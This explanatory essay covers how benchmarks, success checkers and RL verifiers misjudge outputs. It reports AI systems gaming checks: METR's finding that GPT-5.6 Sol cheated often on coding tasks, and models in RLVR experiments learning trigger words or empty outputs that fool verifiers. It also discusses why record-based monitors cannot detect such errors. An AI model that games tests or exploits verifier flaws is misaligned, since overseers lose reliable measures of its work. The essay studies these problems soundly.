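The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Poor test coverage may explain some of those passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

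### The cost of a stricter test

The obvious remedy for false acceptances is to add tests, but the extra tests may also reject valid outputs.

When Yu and colleagues inspected their strengthened tests by hand, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the reference patch. One of these tasks concerns pytest, a testing tool that crashed when it tried to display certain binary data. The developers' fix also limits the displayed text to 42 characters, a requirement that wasn't in the problem report. A new test enforced this limit, so it would have rejected a patch that stopped the crash but displayed more text.

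Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for these 53 tasks before they counted the 2,184 rejected patches. Without those tasks, the count is 1,683, or about 15% of the 11,041. Nearly a quarter of the rejections therefore come from tasks whose stricter tests were wrong at first. The corrected tests may be sound, but these rejections are less trustworthy than the rest.

They also report a "false-negative rate" of 10.6%, which is the share of tasks with at least one faulty new test (53 tasks). Nobody has measured the share of valid patches that the new tests rejected, which could be higher or lower.

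Tuzikov measured the trade-off more directly. His benchmark tests how well AI systems repair the software that steers a robot, and it evaluates each patch by running the robot in a simulator. To test this criterion, he wrote 11 patches that hide a fault without repairing it and 5 correct patches that differ from the reference patch.

The benchmark's original rule checks whether each run falls within a range based on the reference patch's runs. Tuzikov also tried a statistical rule that compares all of a patch's runs with all of the reference's. It rejects the patch if chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The significance level sets the threshold for "unlikely", and raising it makes the rule stricter.

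| Rule | Counterfeits rejected | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 0 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Statistical rule, 0.1% level | 1 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Statistical rule, 1% level | 4 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Statistical rule, 5% level | 7 of 11 | 1 of 5 |

Catching the first four counterfeits in this sample required rejecting no correct patches, and catching three more required rejecting one. The sample is very small, though. A criterion that accepts all five correct patches here could still wrongly reject as many as 45% of correct patches in general.

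Four counterfeits passed even the strictest rule. In one task, a user can crash the robot's software by changing a setting to zero, which causes a division by zero. The reference patch replaces the zero with a safe value. The counterfeit reports that it has accepted the new setting but stores it where no other part of the program reads it, so legitimate changes have no effect either. The robot moves the same way under both patches.

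Tuzikov explains the limit as follows. Let σ be the full state of the system and π(σ) the part that the benchmark records. A rule that sees only the record can distinguish a counterfeit from the reference only if

π(σ_counterfeit) ≠ π(σ_reference)

If the two records are the same, no stricter rule will help, and the benchmark has to record more.

Repeating a test can also make it stricter. Tuzikov's benchmark accepts a patch only if it passes in all three simulated runs, and the runs vary by chance. A correct patch that passes a single run 90% of the time would pass all three about 73% of the time (0.9³), so the benchmark would reject more than a quarter of such patches.

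### Robots that only seem to finish the job

Similar problems occur in robotics. Researchers often compare control systems in simulation, where a short program called a success checker decides whether the robot followed its instructions. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the checkers for 142 tasks in three benchmarks. They call a false acceptance a phantom success and a false rejection a silent failure.

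Benchmark designers commonly confirm that a checker accepts an expert demonstration. This shows that it accepts one valid way to do the task, but not that it accepts others or rejects half-finished attempts. Song and colleagues therefore had a language model read each task's instruction and the checker's code, and propose situations in which the two would conflict. The model proposed 568 situations and tried to build them in the simulator. In 183 of them, the checker gave the verdict the model had predicted.

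A second model then looked at images of each scene without seeing the code. It threw out about two-thirds of the cases, often because the situation could arise only if someone moved an object by artificial means. After Song and colleagues removed duplicates, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained. Two people examined the images and agreed that the checker was wrong in every case.

| Benchmark | Phantom successes | Silent failures |
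|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 21 |

The checkers in RoboCasa365 tend to be too lenient. For example, one counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup. RoboDojo's checkers tend to require too much, such as one that rejects a digit 8 placed upside down, although it looks the same either way up and the instruction doesn't mention its orientation.

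One check in RoboTwin 2.0 both accepts failed placements and rejects successful ones. The benchmark's checkers count an object as released only if the last command sent to the gripper was above 0.8. In one case, the robot holds a computer mouse 21 centimetres above the stand where it belongs and sends the command to open, and the checker records a success before the fingers have moved. In another, a cup stands on its coaster and the arm has moved away, but the checker records a failure because the last command was only 0.7. Checks on the gripper command account for nine phantom successes and six silent failures in this benchmark.

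Changing the threshold wouldn't solve both problems. A threshold of 0.6 would accept the cup, but the checker would still accept the mouse in mid-air. A stricter threshold would accept fewer bad outputs but reject more good ones. Song and colleagues instead measured whether the gripper's fingers were pressing on the object, and this check is correct in both cases.

In ten of the phantom successes, the checker recorded a success while the robot still held the object. When Song and colleagues let the simulation continue with the gripper opening, all ten objects ended up in the right place. Because the benchmark ends an attempt at the first success, its record doesn't show whether the robot was credited slightly early or would never have released the object.

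Song and colleagues built these situations on purpose, so the 61 defects don't show how often real systems run into them. To find out, they repaired the checkers and scored the same attempts by existing systems with the original and repaired versions. On RoboTwin 2.0, which they ran in full, between 3.1% and 5.6% of verdicts changed. For one system, 5.6% of verdicts changed but the success rate fell by only 3.9 percentage points, because wrongly rejected attempts offset some of the wrongly accepted ones.

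The largest change was on RoboDojo, where re-scoring changed the verdict on 10 of one system's 110 attempts (9.1%) and raised its success rate from 30.0% to 39.1%. But Song and colleagues re-scored only the 11 RoboDojo tasks in which they had found a defect, with ten layouts of each.

The repairs didn't change the ranking of the systems on any of the three benchmarks, but they changed some results on individual tasks a lot. In a task where the robot has to press a bell, one system's success rate fell from 95% to 20%. The original checker relied on a contact signal that the simulator can report across a gap of up to two centimetres, so the robot could pass by stopping just above the bell.

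### Mistakes in an answer key

A mathematics problem with one definite answer should be much easier to grade. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains hundreds of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A program can check a submitted answer against the reference answer, and this comparison is close to exact if the reference answer is correct.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

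If a problem has one right answer and the key contains a different one, the grader rejects every correct answer and accepts the key's wrong one. A single error like this makes the criterion neither necessary nor sufficient, and a stricter or looser comparison won't fix it. A Sudoku checker avoids this problem because it doesn't need an answer key.

The 42% is the share of problems with errors, not of wrong verdicts. When a problem's answer key is wrong, the verdict is wrong only if someone submits the right answer or the key's answer, and most attempts at very hard problems may produce neither. Some errors may also have been in a problem's wording.

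In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. The final figure after human review was higher, but it may include less serious errors.

### One model with three scores

Sometimes the main uncertainty is about which outputs should count as successes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes how METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, using more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

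In many runs the model broke the rules or exploited loopholes. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. It calculated the time horizon under three rules, and R&D World reports the results:

- **Cheating runs count as failures:** about 11.3 hours.
- **Cheating runs are left out:** about 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
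- **Cheating runs count as successes:** more than 270 hours.

The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

METR usually counts a cheating run as a failure, which seems right if the question is whether that run did the task as intended. But the time horizon is supposed to measure what the model can do, and a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so this rule may underestimate the time horizon. Counting cheating runs as successes almost certainly overestimates it. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions, but it removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

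All three figures also depend on how well METR detects cheating. If a run passes by cheating and nobody notices, it counts as a success under every rule.

### The standard that auditors use

One clear case, such as the mouse hanging in the air, is enough to show that a criterion isn't exact. Measuring how often a criterion is wrong is much harder, because auditors have to judge many less obvious cases, and they judge them using another imperfect criterion.

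Many audits of software repair use the developers' patch as their standard. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct had different code from the developers' version, so requiring the same code would have rejected about a quarter of them. Comparing what the programs do is better, but it can still reject correct patches because the developers' patch may include changes unrelated to the problem. Wang and colleagues judged four patches correct despite a difference in behaviour, and for two of them the developers' patch included such changes.

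Human reviewers are sometimes unsure or inconsistent too. Wang and colleagues couldn't decide about two-thirds of the patches they inspected, and OpenAI's two reviews of the same 286 tasks differed by 49. The software that reports test results can also be at fault. Wu and colleagues describe an early study of automatic repair in which researchers patched the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter was then used to help determine whether it passed its own tests.

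The effect of an auditor's own errors can be large. Let x be the true share of passing patches that are wrong. Suppose the audit rejects a share s of the wrong patches and a share e of the correct ones. The share that it rejects overall is then

r = s·x + e·(1 − x)

so the true share is x = (r − e)/(s − e).

Yu and colleagues' tests rejected 19.8% of passing patches, but the share that was actually wrong depends on the tests' own error rates. For example, if the tests catch 90% of wrong patches and reject 10% of correct ones, about 12% of the passing patches were wrong. If they catch 60% of wrong patches and reject 2% of correct ones, about 31% were wrong. Both pairs of error rates are hypothetical, and either would produce the reported 19.8%.

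To measure s and e, auditors need patches whose validity they already know. They can write some themselves, as Tuzikov did with his counterfeits. But planted mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes AI systems make, so the error rates on planted mistakes may not apply to AI-written patches.

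## What happens when AI systems are trained against an imperfect criterion

An auditor who finds a wrong verdict in a benchmark can correct the score, but wrong verdicts used to train a system are harder to undo because they change its behavior. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model produces answers, a verifier marks each one 1 or 0, and a training algorithm makes answers like the ones marked 1 more likely. In mathematics the verifier usually compares the final answer with a key, and in programming it runs tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when the verifier makes mistakes, and reports that most openly released reasoning models now depend on RLVR.

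A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so a passing answer is 0.75 above it and a failing answer is 0.25 below. The algorithm then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

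### Errors that strike at random

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right answer with probability b, whatever the answer looks like. A model that is right with probability p then earns an average reward of

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

If a criterion rewards 10% of wrong outputs with 1 point and fails to reward 20% of right ones, a model's average reward is 0.1 + 0.7p, where p is the fraction of its outputs that are right. A model that is right 40% of the time gets 0.38 on average, and one that is right 50% of the time gets 0.45. The errors shrink the difference between the two models from 0.10 to 0.07. The better model still gets more reward as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. If they add up to exactly 100%, all models get the same average reward, and if they add up to more, worse models get more.

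This condition doesn't depend on the base rate of valid outputs. A criterion that accepts every valid output and 1% of invalid ones is 100 times as likely to reward a given valid output as a given invalid one, even when valid outputs are so rare that most accepted outputs are invalid. A criterion that is nearly useless for certifying a single output can therefore be useful for training, although the model will rarely produce a valid output to learn from.

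*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to correct for the errors in two ways. The first method replaces each mark v with (v − a)/(1 − a − b). With the error rates above, a pass counts as about 1.29 and a fail as about −0.14, so right answers average exactly 1 and wrong answers average 0. The second method needs only b. It weights a pass by b and a fail by b − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8, so the weights average 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. On average, this moves the model in the same direction as perfect marking would.

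They tested the second method on four models, using a rule-based checker that sometimes rejects right answers written in an unexpected form. In the "appeals" versions, a small language model rechecks answers that the checker rejected. The table shows the average percentage of right answers on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and correction |
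|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |

Training against the imperfect checker improved every model. Training against a language model's judgements helped less and left the Llama model worse than before. Appeals alone did worse than the plain checker on three of the four models. An appeal can only turn a rejection into an acceptance, so the small language model may have accepted wrong answers along with right ones.

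The correction gave the best average for every model, 1.4 to 2.4 points above the plain checker. Cai and colleagues explain that GRPO's usual rescaling within each group would cancel the correction, so they bypass that step. Some of the gain may therefore come from the change in scaling.

Another experiment tested errors that depend on how an answer looks. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in standard formats but 45% in riskier ones, such as decimals. It always gave the same verdict on the same answer, so its mistakes didn't average out when the model repeated itself. Right answers still earned more on average than wrong ones in every format. Based on the formula, one would expect slower learning, but the smaller Qwen model's average score fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. With each of the two corrections, the score rose instead, to 31.2% and 31.9%.

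### Errors that a model can learn to cause

The formula has fixed values for a and b, but training changes the outputs the verifier checks. Suppose a verifier's only fault is that it accepts any answer containing the word "therefore". If the model uses the word in 1% of its answers, a starts at about 1% and the verifier looks excellent. But an answer containing the word always gets a reward of 1, and other answers get it only if they are right. Training therefore makes the word more common until nearly every answer contains it. By then a is close to 100%, and a right answer containing the word gets the same reward as a wrong one containing it.

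Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that planted faults like this in a verifier for simple arithmetic. With correct marking, the model learned to answer 85.6% of questions correctly. When the verifier also accepted wrong answers containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When it instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger phrase that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because using it gave too little advantage. The loss depended on how much the trigger raised an answer's expected reward and how often the model used it before training.

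*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes from controlled experiments of this kind that neither the overall error rate nor the quantity 1 − a − b predicts well whether training will slow down, stall or collapse. Both are averages over outputs, and they don't show whether the errors share a feature that the model can learn to produce.

Verifiers that nobody sabotaged can also have such features. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model acting as judge tended to accept answers that opened as if they were about to reason. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". False rejections can also change how a model behaves. When a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese.

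Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that true quality can rise and then fall while the score from a learned reward model keeps rising. Researchers have since seen scores diverge from quality when a fixed program gives the reward, too.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026) give an extreme example in *Better Call Reward*. They trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. The reward climbed steadily, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most of the fall came from missing answers, as the share of responses containing a properly formatted answer dropped from 90% to 10.9%. The reward favoured responses longer than the system's limit of 256 tokens (word pieces), and the answer was supposed to come last, so the limit often cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell how much of the change is due to the cut-off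 and how much to the model learning not to answer.

### Weak tests that did little damage

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much harm the faults in ordinary tests do, which experiments with planted faults cannot show. Zhang fixed the main tests and margins of the experiment in advance. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Another project, MBPP+, had written about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding five copies for passing the original tests and five for passing the extra ones. The five copies in each group used different random seeds.

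Copies trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other copies, but scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 new tasks graded with extra tests. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for this gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. Both sets of copies did better than the untrained model.

The weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests. Zhang checked all of them under written rules and judged 47.6% to be actually wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a faulty extra test or an input the task didn't allow. Zhang's estimate was 68.8% under the first version of the rules, and it fell as more reasons to excuse the programs emerged. In two other model families, the shares that were actually wrong were 45.4% and 62.8%. The experiment therefore compares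 a weak criterion with a stricter one that is also imperfect.

These errors were persistent, since a wrong program that passes three fixed tests will pass them every time. The model didn't learn to exploit them partly because a wrong program received no more reward than a right one, so GRPO favored neither when a group contained both. The wrong programs also had no trick in common. On the task where the most wrong programs were rewarded over time, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. A model that learns to write "python" can do so on every question, but a program that happens to pass three tests for one exercise doesn't help with the next.

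Training could still have favoured wrong code. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the reward went to false acceptances. But the share of rewards going to false acceptances didn't grow detectably. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, which suggests that the tests rewarded existing mistakes without introducing new ones.

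Zhang also found that the rewarded errors could be predicted before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs per task, and Zhang recorded what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false acceptances during training. The check takes little compute, so someone preparing a training set could use it to decide which tests to repair first.

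The result covers models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and a short training run. Zhang later trained two of the model families for 800 steps and again found no growth, though for one of them the test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points. A larger model might learn a general trick that these models did not.

### Where the studies disagree

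Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. This explains many apparent contradictions, such as why some researchers report that an imperfect verifier is good enough while others report that noisy answer keys are destructive. The first group mostly flipped marks at random, while the second replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own mistakes, so training reinforced errors the model already tended to make. This lowered the model's score by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

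Even for random errors, the formula is only a rough guide. In one study, researchers reversed all the marks on 40% of the questions, which makes 1 − a − b equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% under correct marking. With half the questions reversed, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning. The effect also depends on how the reversals are distributed. In a study of code generation, reversing all the marks in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual marks lowered them by 3 to 4.7 points.

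Researchers also give practitioners conflicting advice. Some recommend avoiding false acceptances first, and others recommend making 1 − a − b as large as possible. In one experiment that held this quantity at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 under correct marking. This result slightly favours avoiding false acceptances first. The case for doing so is much stronger when a model can trigger false acceptances at will.

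Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a benchmark after training on random rewards, which carry no information about the answers, and 29.1 points after training on correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. One explanation is that the algorithm amplifies useful behaviors the model already has. Another is that the benchmark was in the model's earlier training data, since the model could complete 54.6% of the problems when given only their first part, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Under either explanation, a rising score during training isn't good evidence that the model is learning the task from the criterion.

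This matters for the whole literature because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

### When reward rises while correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training on an imperfect verifier makes a model worse. The paper assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response, so passing it is necessary for correctness but may not be sufficient. It also assumes that the verifier, the questions and the standard of correctness stay fixed, and that training takes infinitely small steps in exactly the direction that raises average reward fastest. The results therefore do not depend on chance in sampling.

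Let r be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward, and let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then c = r(1 − q). For very small changes,

change in c = (1 − q) × change in r − r × change in q

Under these assumptions r never falls, but correctness falls whenever the loss from a rising q outweighs the gain from a rising r. If r goes from 50% to 60% while q goes from 20% to 40%, correctness drops from 40% to 36% even though the reward rises.

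Moya and colleagues then ask when q rises. For each group of responses, let s be the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. Write s_C for correct responses, s_E for accepted errors and s_N for rejected responses. The wrong share of accepted responses grows exactly when

(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_N) + q‖s_E − s_C‖² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. This could happen if both kinds of accepted response use the same format and the errors are easier to produce. If the term is negative, learning the task favours correct responses over accepted errors. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because errors that are already common make up more of the rewarded examples.

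Training against an imperfect criterion can make correct responses more common at first and then less common. Suppose an AI system has three possible responses to a question, of which one is correct, one is an error that the criterion accepts, and one is rejected. In the simplest model of training, the more common of the two accepted responses widens its lead over the other. If the system starts by giving the correct response 20% of the time, the accepted error 30% and the rejected response 50%, the correct response initially becomes more common because probability moves away from the rejected one. Once the rejected response has little probability left, the accepted error grows at the correct response's expense.

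Moya and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulations. When errors made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, so someone who checked it only early in the run would have missed the decline. At 50%, correctness fell throughout the recorded period.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question came with a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The hint made the error very easy to find, so the experiment shows that the decline can happen in a real model but gives little evidence of how often it does.

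### What the scores can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can be guaranteed to catch this during training, even with a record of every question, response, verdict and change to the model.

The proof compares two cases that differ only in whether all the responses the verifier accepts are correct or some are wrong. The verifier, the starting model and the random choices made during training are the same. The model therefore gives the same first response in both cases, and the verifier gives it the same mark, so the algorithm makes the same change to the model. The same is then true of every later response. The two records never differ, because correctness affects them only through the verifier. A monitor that uses only the record will therefore raise an alarm in both cases or in neither.

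Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong isn't enough to find them. However the accepted responses divide into correct and wrong ones, swapping the two labels would leave the record unchanged, so a monitor that relies on the record alone would label a given response correctly in one case and incorrectly in the other. For the same reason, no adjustment to training based on the record alone is guaranteed to reduce errors without reducing correct responses. An adjustment that did so in one case would reduce correct responses without reducing errors in the other. This limit applies to the common precaution of penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point.

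These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible standard of correctness, but some monitors may still work. Someone who sees that a verifier accepted the empty list as the sorted version of 3, 1, 2 can tell that it made a mistake because they know what sorting means, but that knowledge isn't in the marks.

Scores alone can't show whether a criterion is exact. Suppose a model's pass rate rises from 50% to 95%. The model may have learned the task, or it may have learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the scores could be identical. If the verifier also rejects some correct responses, a low pass rate might mean poor answers or an unfair test. This is a mathematical form of the problem of the criterion. Zhang also had evidence from extra tests. Without them, the additional 8.37 points of reward would have looked like progress.

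### What audits add

In Moya and colleagues' proposal, auditors examine some of the accepted responses and record which are correct. The training algorithm then pushes the model away from the errors they found.

Simply pushing a model away from accepted errors can backfire, because these errors often have a lot in common with correct responses, and the push may suppress those too. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the push that would change how fast the pass rate is rising. Since the verifier accepts every correct response, the pass rate is the share of correct responses plus the share of accepted errors. If the remaining push makes accepted errors less common without affecting the pass rate, it must make correct responses more common by the same amount.

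They prove that errors then decline and correct responses increase, if the push is stronger than the pull of the verifier's rewards towards errors. The proof assumes that the audits cover every error the model could produce, which is unrealistic for most tasks. Auditing fewer errors can still work if a model that avoids those errors also tends to avoid the others. In the digit task, auditing every accepted response raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. Nearly all the errors in that task were probably of one kind, so a few examples may have represented the rest unusually well.

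If the verifier sometimes rejects correct responses, the guarantee no longer holds as stated. Total correctness could fall because the model stops giving correct responses that the verifier rejects, and an audit of accepted responses would not show this.

Audits can also simply measure how many accepted responses are wrong. If auditors draw 300 accepted responses at random and find all of them correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of accepted responses are wrong. They have to repeat the audit as training changes the model's outputs, and the result is only as reliable as their own judgement. Auditors can easily judge whether a list has been sorted correctly, but many tasks people want AI systems to learn have no standard that they can apply so confidently.

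## How common tasks without an exact criterion are, and why

How common tasks without an exact criterion are depends on how one counts tasks. There are infinitely many addition problems, each with an exact criterion, but that doesn't show that most work is easy to grade. It makes more sense to count the tasks people are paid to do, or the hours they spend on them, though the two counts can differ. A bookkeeper might make forty entries that anyone could check, then spend half the day on one letter to an angry client. Most of the bookkeeper's tasks would have an exact criterion, but half the day would go to one that doesn't.

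The count also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. Suppose projects have 20 steps each, and 90% of all steps have an exact criterion. If the exceptions are spread at random, only about 12% of projects (0.9²⁰) have an exact criterion for every step. Exact criteria are then common if each step counts as a task, but rare if each project does.

### Why a task may lack an exact criterion

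Some tasks have a definite right answer that costs too much to find. An auditor could check whether a company recorded two million invoices correctly by comparing each one with the delivery note and the bank statement, but auditors usually check only a sample. More staff or better software would solve this problem, and AI systems may make many such checks cheap.

Some tasks have a clear criterion that can't be checked until long after the choice has to be made. A roof coating meant to last 30 years is valid if the roof is still dry in 30 years. That will be easy to observe then, but someone choosing a new coating today can't wait for the result. Manufacturers can expose samples to strong heat and ultraviolet light for a few weeks, but this is a proxy and may miss damage that takes decades to develop.

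Some outputs are valid only if something is absent. For example, a web server is secure only if it has no weakness an attacker could exploit. One successful attack proves that the server is insecure, but even after a thousand failed attacks, the next one might succeed. A proof can rule out every attack of the kinds a specification describes, but an attacker may use another kind, such as timing the server's replies to work out a secret key. Better tools can therefore make the problem much smaller, but they can't remove it while nobody can list all the ways to attack.

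A task may also have too many valid outputs to list. If each sentence in a ten-sentence passage can be translated well in three ways, the passage has 59,049 good translations, and comparison with one reference rejects all but one of them. A criterion can cover that many outputs if it states what they have in common, as the criterion for sorting does for millions of valid orders, but nobody can briefly state what good translations have in common. Bilingual readers can still recognise most of them, so a good enough judge might come close to an exact criterion without a written definition.

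In other cases, the output has to suit circumstances that the criterion omits. A satay recipe can be excellent and still be a bad answer for someone whose guest is allergic to peanuts. Telling the grader about the guest solves this case, but solving every case would require knowing in advance which facts matter, and if Waismann was right about open texture, no list of them is ever complete.

Finally, experts may disagree about what is good even when they know all the facts. Two judges of a short-story prize may agree that one story has better prose and the other a better plot, and still choose different winners. The organisers could have a hundred judges vote, which would give them a measurable criterion, but the vote would measure which story these judges prefer. Someone who thinks the majority has poor taste would have no reason to accept it as a measure of which story is better.

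Money can therefore remove the first of these obstacles and reduce most of the others, but it can't settle a disagreement about what is good. Many tasks face several obstacles at once. Finding out whether a new school curriculum works is expensive, but even if it were cheap, the most important effects would still take years to appear, and parents would still disagree about what schools are for.

### What surveys of work measure

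A search found no survey that directly estimates the share of tasks with an exact criterion. The closest study it found, *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), examines which jobs AI systems could learn through reinforcement learning. The study used Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google language model, to assess 17,951 task statements from O\*NET, a database that describes each American occupation as a list of short task statements. The model excluded tasks that need a body, such as laying stone, which made up 43.9% of the tasks it scored. It then rated the other 10,045 on eight scales, including one for how well someone could verify the result. On that scale, 1 means that only rare experts could judge the work and that they would disagree, while 10 means that a program could check it with certainty.

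The average verification score was 5.2. At least a quarter of the tasks scored 3 or lower, and at most a quarter scored 8 or higher, the range where one would expect to find exact criteria. If the ratings are right, only a minority of non-physical tasks have an exact criterion.

The ratings may not be good enough to show this. The model rated each task from only a job title and a short statement, without trying to write a verifier. Its instructions were to allow for methods that might arrive within five years, including AI judges, so a fairly high score may mean only that such a judge could grade the work tolerably well. Two other models' overall scores for the same tasks correlated well with Gemini's (0.87 and 0.90), but one of them gave noticeably higher scores, and all three may share the same mistakes. The figures also count each statement once, whether it describes five minutes of someone's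 week or most of it.

The same task description can cover very different work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give the example "Prepare reports". For a statistical assistant this means formatting tables of numbers, which a program could check, but for a chief sustainability officer it means weighing qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties.

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, used AI to score 19,265 O\*NET statements on whether the worker produces something or judges it. These scores don't show which tasks have exact criteria, since either kind of work may have one, but they do show how hard it is to survey tasks for such a property. In a random sample of 200 statements, the scores correlated 0.81 with the average of four human coders. But the coders disagreed so much that Gan concludes no single correct score exists for an individual task. A survey that asked people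 to sort tasks into crisp and fuzzy might well have the same problem, because there seems to be no exact criterion for how fuzzy a task is.

Gan also explains why the share of outputs that a program can check matters. Suppose a program can check 20% of a team's outputs, and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% get checked in total. If AI doubles the number of outputs and the team hires nobody, people can check only a quarter of the rest, and the total falls to 40%. If a program could check everything, the total would stay at 100%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a shortage of exact criteria becomes more serious as outputs get easier to produce.

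Benchmarks can't be used to estimate how common tasks without an exact criterion are, because tasks that are hard to grade seldom become benchmark tasks. Bercovich, for example, tells reviewers to reject subjective tasks. The evidence for Wei's verifier's law has the same bias. The bias is probably worst for long projects, which contain more decisions that are hard to check. It may also make AI systems look better than they are, since they seem to do best on tasks where they can check their own progress.

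*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, scores benchmark tasks on 16 features that often make real work messier, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each feature adds one point. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. On one of METR's two sets of tasks, AI agents did worse on the messier tasks than task length would predict, although they improved over time at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. Several of the features have little to do with grading, and the scores don't measure how messy an ordinary job is, but they suggest that results on these tasks may not carry over to jobs with many more of the features.

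Researchers should be able to collect a less biased sample from ordinary work. Before starting a task, an engineer could save a copy of the project and write a rough note of the aim. After finishing, they could give an AI system the same starting point and decide whether its result could replace their own. Someone who has just done the work can probably judge another attempt in a small fraction of the time the work took. Judging would be harder for strategy documents or exploratory research, where even the person who did the work may not know how good it is.

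### Judgement calls in alignment research

Counting tasks also gives trivial and vital ones equal weight. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, some of them too important to get wrong. They consider a plan in which AI systems gradually take over the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable system is safe to release. The final product is an estimate of how likely the new system is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

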